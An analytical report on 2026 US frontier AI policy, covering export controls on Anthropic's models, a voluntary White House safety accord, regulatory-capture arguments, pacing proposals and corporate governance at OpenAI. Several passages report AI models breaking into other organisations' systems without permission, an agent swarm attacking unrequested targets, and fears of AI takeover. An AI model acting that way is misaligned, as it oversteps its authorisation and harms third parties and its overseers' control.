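The order also focuses mainly on cyberattacks. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, urged officials to consider biological and chemical dangers and a model's ability to speed up AI research. One of them, Theo Bearman, wanted the review to include models companies never plan to release, since developers use their most capable systems internally first.

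### Export controls on a chatbot

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center described the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, but the controls led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone.

Export controls usually stop goods from leaving the country, but they can also cover technology that a company shares with foreigners inside the United States. An AI service that anyone can join cannot quickly check its users' nationality. That is probably why a ban on foreign users became a ban on all users. The models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

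At first nobody outside the government knew whether it had singled out Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the answer came two weeks later, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also had to wait for approval. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

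The episode shook the industry, where many leaders had backed Trump because he promised to leave them alone. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some now missed Biden-style regulation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model but objected to how it had done so. Transformer's writer called the episode the worst version of licensing because officials acted after the release and without clear criteria.

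### Is it a licensing system?

On 4 August, officials met the leading AI companies at the White House and settled the voluntary framework the June order had called for. They did not publish it, which made smaller developers unhappy, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

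In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a company that follows it may still share a model with foreign governments.

Adam Conner set out the full argument in an earlier Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a government request as optional. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank critical of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank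 well to its right, reaches the same conclusion.

The label fits in one respect, because both companies needed permission before they could act in June. But licensing normally comes with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes testing whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can tell what makes a model subject to review. At present they can't. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the tests for hacking ability could help hackers, but officials could still publish a threshold so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

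A developer that refused to cooperate and went to court would probably win if the government relied on the June order alone. But export controls rest on a statute, and a company that sued would have to keep its new model off the market while it waited for a ruling. OpenAI's delay lasted 12 days, which is less time than a lawsuit would take.

Conner thinks the government should keep this power. The Center for American Progress article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It asks Congress to authorise temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Without those limits, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested.

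### The accord of September 2026

By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, six weeks before the midterm elections, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

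On 29 September Trump invited technology executives to lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, as did chief executives Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. The one-page accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

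The signatories agreed to four layers of controls. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, watching for cyber, biological and chemical threats and making sure models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will then check it again. A committee of independent directors will receive all the reports and see that problems get fixed. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) has the fullest account of these terms. Mascellino adds that the companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

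The accord has no penalties or deadlines, and it assigns no public body to verify compliance. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer with weak controls that worked as designed would pass.

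None of the four layers obliges a company to delay a model or give up revenue, which putting safety first would sometimes require. The directors' committee might insist on a costly repair, but boards already have that power. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

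Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with room to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in effect that no voluntary document would be enough, and called for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

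Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it directly. It could still gain some legal force indirectly. If a company copies the four layers into the safety plan that California makes it publish, the state can penalise it for misleading the public about them. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if it made false claims about its audits. Both routes punish a company for misdescribing its safeguards without making those safeguards any stronger.

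### What became of the promised board

Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Within a week he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force looks like a substitute for the ten-person board, although Trump has not clearly said so.

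The force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which falls around mid-February 2027. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. California already requires such reports by law, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The accord provides no sanction for a developer that doesn't report, so the warning must rest on the government's other powers, including export controls and its choice of suppliers, which no developer could dismiss as theoretical after June.

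### What Anthropic's refusal cost it

The government had already used its power as a customer against Anthropic in February, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label effectively barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank in Cairo. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted.

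Anthropic's lawsuits produced opposite results partly because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. In August the California court ruled on one and found retaliation, and in September the appeals panel ruled on the other and sided with the Pentagon. Two of the panel's three judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The panel's ruling still stood in mid-November.

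That reasoning could apply to any developer, because all of them can change or restrict their own models. Anthropic stood out because it had said in advance which uses it would refuse. The ruling therefore gives other companies a reason to keep such limits vague, or not to have any.

Anthropic's direct loss was small, since its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, little more than a day's revenue at the company's current rate. The larger risk was that contractors and cautious businesses would also drop Claude, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it could not know how many would. Its later growth suggests that most stayed. But the Pentagon found another supplier almost immediately, so the refusal did not leave the military without advanced AI.

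### Three ways to read the record

One explanation is that industry writes the policy. Another is that the government punishes companies it dislikes, and a third is that officials improvise under pressure.

| Event | Industry writes policy | Government punishes disfavoured firms | Officials improvise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Partly fits | Neutral | Counts against |
| Pentagon designation, February 2026 | Counts against | Fits | Neutral |
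| Redrafted order, June 2026 | Partly fits | Neutral | Fits |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| Delay of GPT-5.6, June | Counts against | Counts against | Fits |
| Unpublished framework, August | Partly fits | Neutral | Fits |
| Accord, September | Fits | Counts against | Fits |

Improvisation explains more of the events than any other account, but this is weak evidence because almost any sequence of decisions can look improvised. The timing is better evidence. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony after guests had arrived, then controlled the release of two companies' models within weeks of disclaiming any such system. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described an administration that opposed regulation in principle but intervened case by case. Even on the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.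 An industry that controlled policy would have avoided this uncertainty, and a government set on punishing one company would have had no reason to hold up that company's main rival.

The accord is the best evidence for industry control. Despite public anger and a run of embarrassing incidents, the companies could largely meet its commitments without changing their practices. Yet they could not prevent the June interventions. OpenAI had to wait for approval even though its president and his wife were among the largest donors to Trump's super PAC. The industry seems to have been more successful at avoiding general legal duties than at protecting particular products from intervention.

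The evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic is strong in the Pentagon case, where a court found retaliation. It is much weaker for the export controls, because Mythos was unusually good at hacking and the controls lasted under three weeks. Anthropic did fare worse than OpenAI, since it had to withdraw products that customers were already using while OpenAI only postponed a launch. Hostility could explain the difference, but so could the fact that Anthropic's models were already public when officials acted, whereas OpenAI had Anthropic's example as a warning. In August and September the White House invited Anthropic to resume talks, which suggests it was not trying to destroy the company.

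Whichever explanation is right, companies now face a government that can stop a model but has not said publicly what would lead it to do so. They have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the president, which does not make their models safer. A careful developer could fare worse than a careless one because it quarreled with the Pentagon. A published standard with a right of appeal would at least reward developers for better safeguards.

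## Is a developer that asks for regulation seeking to capture it?

Several AI companies now say they want binding rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, replied that they want regulatory capture. Critics make the same charge against companies that fight regulation, so the charge needs a clearer definition before anyone can test it.

### What capture means

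The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971, when he wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this claim to technology law. A few companies each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while millions of customers each lose a little and rarely notice. Companies often want the state to protect them from new competitors. In a commonly cited example, the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years, as the columnist Erick Erickson recalled in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

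Ernesto Dal Bó's literature review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) defines capture broadly as any process through which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. Under the broad definition, a charity that wins a safety law has also captured the state, so the charge is often true but not very interesting. Nobody can have captured federal regulation of frontier AI in the narrow sense yet, because Congress has not created a regulator for it.

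*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a useful standard. Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry intended this shift and helped to cause it. Most accusations of capture against AI companies address only what the companies want.

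Companies can also gain control over an agency by giving it so much technical material that hardly anyone else can follow its decisions. The law professor Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for this in 2010. A law that required long risk assessments could have this effect if the agency had too few experts to read them.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why selfish and principled people often support the same law. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, later a funder of Leading the Future, compared researchers worried about AI to the Baptists and chief executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers. Anthropic is hard to classify this way because its leaders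 could be both.

### Weaker rules, or rules that rivals can't afford

Critics accuse Leading the Future's backers of trying to weaken the rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. They accuse Anthropic, and since 2023 have also accused OpenAI, of wanting strict rules that would raise their rivals' costs. One could test the first charge by looking for duties that disappeared from a bill, and the second by looking at who pays for the duties that remain.

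OpenAI has been accused both of seeking regulation to shut out competitors and of lobbying to weaken it. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI law. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If OpenAI had wanted licences in order to shut out competitors, it gave up on the idea within two years.

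Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety work can help companies avoid oversight. A developer that publishes its own tests and alignment methods can steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Because a company can weaken rules this way while talking constantly about safety, its safety language doesn't show which kind of capture it seeks, if any.

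A narrow definition of safety could also suit the companies. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences and found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with harms such as chatbot addiction or the loss of users' own skills. They blame this partly on the industry's influence over academic research, and note that companies have no financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. But they admit that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception, and they did not count research on losing control of AI. The study therefore can't show that concern about extinction drew attention away from the other harms.

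### The calls for a slowdown

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and more employees signed later. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They did not propose a licence, a threshold or a fine, so their request offered little that one company could use against another.

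Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating the pace of development among companies in democracies, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would need government support.

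*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay or its direction within nine hours. It suggests that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

Seventeen days later, the companies signed the White House accord. It included the easiest step, outside checks, but only as a voluntary measure, and it set no limit on speed. This is the outcome Yew and Judge warn about. But Amodei still asked for legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

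*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the proposed rules. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or government-licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee.

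The other two principles concern speed. Developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei opposes a general pause. He wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and data centres, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

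*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and they want developers to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's ideas had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". That may be true of Republicans in Washington, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's proposal.

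### What the critics say

Sacks wrote in reply to the November plan that a big developer can spread the fixed cost of audits and evaluators over enormous sales of a single family of models, but a business that makes many small custom models can't. In September he had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

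Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist who has long written about big business and government, thinks the word "capture" is too lenient on the companies. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that big business has no need to capture the regulations because it is "the father of the regulations" and has controlled them from the start. The argument has some merit, since Amodei published an outline for a law before Congress had passed one, and legislators will find it easier to edit his outline than to write their own. But someone has to write the first draft, and legislators already have competing bills to work from.

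Erickson's column, which also ran in The Patriot Post (2026), accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel". Some on the left are suspicious too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejected Trump's view that no regulation is needed but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Part of the trouble is that "pacing" can mean many different things. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects opponents to keep accusing supporters of wanting things they don't want until someone defines the term. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Under that definition, a pacing law need not restrict the small business models Sacks worries about.

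Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. His interests do not refute his argument about fixed costs, just as Anthropic's revenue does not refute Amodei's argument about swarms.

### Four tests

Motives are hard to observe, but the terms of a proposed rule and the sponsor's later conduct are not.

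| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind its sponsor most? | Depends how the waiting period works | Probably, under the 2023 licensing idea | No |
| Does it exempt small firms? | Largely, since it targets frontier companies | Largely, in 2023 | Yes, along with most large ones |
| Does the sponsor accept outside enforcement? | Yes, but perhaps only in narrow cases | Yes in 2023, no in 2025 | Wants to limit state enforcement |
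| Does it keep its position when that is costly? | Partly | No | Hard to test, since weak rules cost its donors little |

A lobby for deregulation easily passes the test on small firms, so no single row is decisive.

The proposed wait would restrict the use of AI to build better AI, which Mowshowitz considers the core of Anthropic's business plan. If the wait applied only to models that beat the best existing one, the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up. If it applied whenever a company improved on its own last model, every company would wait equally and the leader would keep its lead. A legislator worried about capture should ask for the first version, which burdens the leader more, provided that it doesn't encourage the other companies to race.

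The cartel charge deserves an answer because even a rule that binds every company equally can be profitable for all of them. In Gan's model, racing labs would be better off at a much slower pace, so developers could want a collective slowdown for purely selfish reasons.

A cartel normally raises prices by restricting supply, but a rule that paces AI development can lower them by increasing supply. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move much of their computing power away from making models more capable, and that independent auditors verify how they use it. In its illustration, research on capabilities falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers would get more access to existing models but wait longer for better ones. Larsen and Dean work for the AI Futures Project,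 which doesn't sell models. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year, which they think is probably still too little to prevent an AI takeover. If companies support only pacing rules that also restrict sales or lock in market shares, the cartel explanation will be much more plausible.

The measures against China are the part of Amodei's plan that most plainly helps Anthropic. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hinder cheap competitors and put very little burden on Anthropic. They also have a safety purpose, since Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Even if the measures serve that purpose, legislators shouldn't count them as a sacrifice by Anthropic.

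**Small firms.** If audits and evaluators cost a company $50 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, they would take 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate and 10% of the revenue of a firm with $500 million. If the law exempted firms with revenue below $500 million, Sacks's small model-makers would pay nothing, and a challenger just above the threshold would pay the largest share of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act would vary duties with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), which should reduce the burden on that challenger.

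However, exemptions can leave risky models uncovered. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. A sponsor that wanted to cover these models might be trying to crush start-ups, or might have noticed a gap. So an exemption based on a model's capabilities would be better evidence of good faith than one based only on a company's revenue.

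**Outside enforcement.** Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution, and the power to block a model's training goes well beyond anything in force. But Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that a draft bill from Anthropic would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Amodei's phrase in November, "unacceptable risk", could cover much more. He may have changed his mind in the six weeks between the two, but if not, the bill is the better guide to what Anthropic would accept.

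Anthropic has a respectable reason to want narrow wording. The government forced two of its models offline in June without a published standard, and Amodei wants a defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But a government that must wait until a catastrophe is imminent may act too late, especially if the danger comes from a model still in training.

**Holding a position when it hurts the company.** OpenAI does badly here. Altman supported licensing in 2023, opposed requiring approval before release in 2025, then moved back towards binding limits in 2026. Brockman co-wrote the November call for shared limits after he and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns for a light national framework. He may have changed his mind. If so, he could easily and persuasively show it by publicly asking the network to change its aims.

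Anthropic has been more consistent, though in 2024 it asked California to drop most enforcement that would apply before harm occurred, and it now wants the federal government to be able to stop training. Its defenders can argue that this shift reflects growing evidence of danger, while critics can point out that Anthropic is now a larger company and can afford to comply with rules that would have hurt it in 2024.

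Anthropic's voluntary steps have been small so far. It now waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve its successors, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require. It also delayed training its next model from November to January. These steps partly answer Sacks's dare. But Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post citing Reuters, that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Many things can move a share price in one morning, but the rise gives no sign that investors expected the steps to be expensive.

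Anthropic's election money needs the same scrutiny as its opponents'. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, the network that Anthropic chiefly funds spent $23.3 million, including $13.2 million to support Alex Bores. Amodei personally gave $1 million. The network also spent almost $1 million to support Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who helped outline the SAFE AI Act in November. If Leading the Future had backed a legislator who then helped write a bill its donors liked, many people would call it capture. The network may well have chosen Maloy because she already agreed with it, but Leading the Future could offer the same defence.

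### Why a selfish motive does not make a rule bad

In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It came to support international limits on them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. The limits were still a good idea, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Likewise, we can't tell from the bootleggers' profits whether Sunday closing reduced drunkenness; we would have to study drinking itself.

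The same goes for a rule on frontier AI. Whether a 60-day wait gives researchers time to find a dangerous flaw doesn't depend on whether Amodei proposed it out of fear or to protect Anthropic's lead. Motive still helps identify which details to check, because a self-interested sponsor tends to shape those that affect its profits in its own favor. Here those include the baseline for the waiting period, the choice of evaluators and the treatment of distillation. A legislator can change any of these without rejecting the whole plan.

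Dickinson draws a stronger conclusion from the theory of capture, that it is usually better to rely on general law, such as liability for harm, because new technology alarms people, legislators respond too early, and the resulting rules entrench large companies and go out of date. This approach is reasonable for deepfakes or defamation by chatbots, but it works much less well for a catastrophe that the company could never pay for, or that leaves no one to sue. Leaving the law alone also benefits particular companies. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports Sacks's view that developers should be responsible for safety and that public fear is "becoming a panic". A developer that agreed with him would save the cost of audits, evaluators and delays, so anyone who distrusts Anthropic because it might profit from regulation has at least as much reason to distrust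 the companies that would profit from having none.

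## Does the law let a company put safety before profit, and did it at OpenAI?

Leaving safety to the developers, as Sacks proposes, can only work if the law lets their directors give up profit for it. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the law gives directors a good deal more freedom than many people believe. It does not require them to make as much money as they can for shareholders.

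Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means serving the company's interests instead of their own, and care means informing themselves before they decide. Delaware judges take the company's interests to mean its long-run value to stockholders, but they rarely second-guess how directors pursue that value. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors made a decision for proper reasons if they were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A stockholder who sues has to overcome this presumption, and few do.

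Suppose a board delays a new model for six months because it might help someone make a biological weapon. The directors could tell a court that an earlier release might have led to lawsuits, new regulation and a damaged brand, and the judge would not ask whether three months would have been enough. The safeguard in the earlier example, which cost $5 billion but was worth only $1 billion to the company, would be harder to defend. The directors would be fairly safe if the minutes showed that they bought it out of a sincere fear of scandal, but they would be taking a legal risk if the minutes showed that they bought it for humanity's sake, knowing stockholders would lose $4 billion.

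Delaware's courts object when directors openly reject profit as a goal. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of Craigslist, a website that runs most classified ads for free, had adopted a measure that would have diluted eBay's minority stake if eBay bought more shares. They said they were protecting Craigslist's public-spirited culture. The judge struck the measure down, refusing to accept a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly seeks not to maximize the economic value" of the company for its stockholders. But he did not order Craigslist to start charging for its free ads, and the founders kept running it much as before because they owned most of the shares.

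Directors have the least freedom when they sell the company. Under the *Revlon* decision of 1986, a board that has decided to sell control must try to get stockholders the best price reasonably available. An ordinary AI company up for sale could not take $90 billion in cash from a careful buyer if a reckless one offered $100 billion.

In 2024, James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued in a Delaware court that Meta's directors should consider the harm its pursuit of profit did to the other companies in investors' portfolios. The judge dismissed the claim, holding that directors serve stockholders as owners of that one company. The ruling implies that a board also has no duty to consider harm to people who own none of the company's stock.

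Delaware law sometimes penalises directors for neglecting safety. In 2021 a judge let stockholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, after two crashes had killed 346 people. But the stockholders claimed that the directors had harmed Boeing, and the settlement money went to Boeing. Such a claim is therefore limited to what the company itself can lose.

### What a public benefit corporation adds

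Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. The board decides that, as Claims Journal (2026) notes in an article about OpenAI.

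The statute also makes the board's choice very hard to challenge. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest meets the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. This protects both a director who delays a profitable model and one who releases it after briefly discussing the risks.

Members of the public cannot sue over how the board balances profit against other interests, even if the company's conduct endangers them. Only stockholders can, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's reported value of $1.25 trillion, 2% is $25 billion, but if OpenAI lists its shares, $2 million will be enough. A listing would therefore let far more people sue the board, including some who want more caution and probably many more who want less.

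The main advantage of a benefit corporation is that its directors can be open about pursuing goals other than profit. Craigslist's founders could have defended their policy much more easily if they had run one. Most lawyers think a benefit corporation's directors may also consider its mission when they choose a buyer. But the law doesn't compel them to put safety first. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and nonprofit advocates, pointed out that directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the company writes one into its charter. Stockholders normally elect the board, so they can replace directors who give up too much profit. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only its board's approval and an ordinary majority of stockholder votes to drop its benefit status.

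Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025. If xAI could drop its legal commitment to the public for more than a year before the press noticed, the commitment probably wasn't affecting its conduct much. xAI's parent, SpaceX, is an ordinary business corporation that Musk controls.

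Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta are also ordinary corporations, but their founders hold shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a little over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta. Their control may matter more than a benefit charter would. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year, call this protecting Meta's long-term value, and keep his job however angry other investors were. The same votes would protect him if he chose to race competitors instead. A safety policy that depends on one person's judgement also fails the test of outlasting the founders.

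### OpenAI's first two structures

OpenAI started with much stronger legal protection than a benefit corporation has. Its founding certificate set it up in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, so it had no shareholders to satisfy (OpenAI, 2017). Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* says its legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" and not to advance anyone's private gain. But OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing. It had raised about $130 million in donations, and as a nonprofit it could not sell shares to raise more.

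In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It capped investors' returns, and the earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that any profit above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit.

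A cap that high makes no difference to a moderately successful company. It would have mattered if OpenAI had come to dominate the economy, because investors would then have gained nothing from further growth. A race would also be most dangerous in that future, so the cap reduced the reward for racing roughly where it needed to.

OpenAI's structure did not make it independent of its suppliers. Fortune (2025) reported that under a 2019 partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft provided expensive computing power and received extensive rights over OpenAI's work.

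### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman but wanted to keep him as president. He resigned within hours. By the next day investors and employees were pressing the board to bring both men back. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), gives a day-by-day account.

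On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. By Fan and Nguyen's count, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, no court had ruled against them, and the investors had almost no legal means of stopping them. But the directors had no control over OpenAI's employees or over Microsoft, which supplied its computing. If nearly all the employees had left for Microsoft, the board would have controlled an organisation that could no longer build or sell much. Many employees also had a financial interest in Altman's return, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of staff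 shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The board's defenders reply that it lost because it handled the dismissal badly. It gave the public almost no evidence against Altman. By Brockman's account, the only manager who knew in advance was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and the board then went through two interim chief executives in three days. The staff letter attacked the directors' competence and conduct. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). If they had explained this in detail on the first day, more employees might have hesitated.

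That reply explains why the board lost so fast, but it is less convincing as an argument that the board could have won. Fan and Nguyen report that the employees who signed also rejected the idea that OpenAI was moving too quickly to be safe, so a clearer warning about safety might not have persuaded them. Microsoft could have offered them jobs no matter how well the board had prepared. To win, the board would probably have needed the support of much of the senior research staff before it acted, and no charter could have given it that support.

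It is also uncertain how much this dispute was about safety. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 the firm concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether a board can remove a popular chief executive than about whether it can delay a dangerous model, which would be much easier for staff to accept.

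The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed while the directors and many of the researchers most concerned with safety left. That fairly describes what followed, but nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the directors had done nothing, and the directors may have expected to lose their influence anyway.

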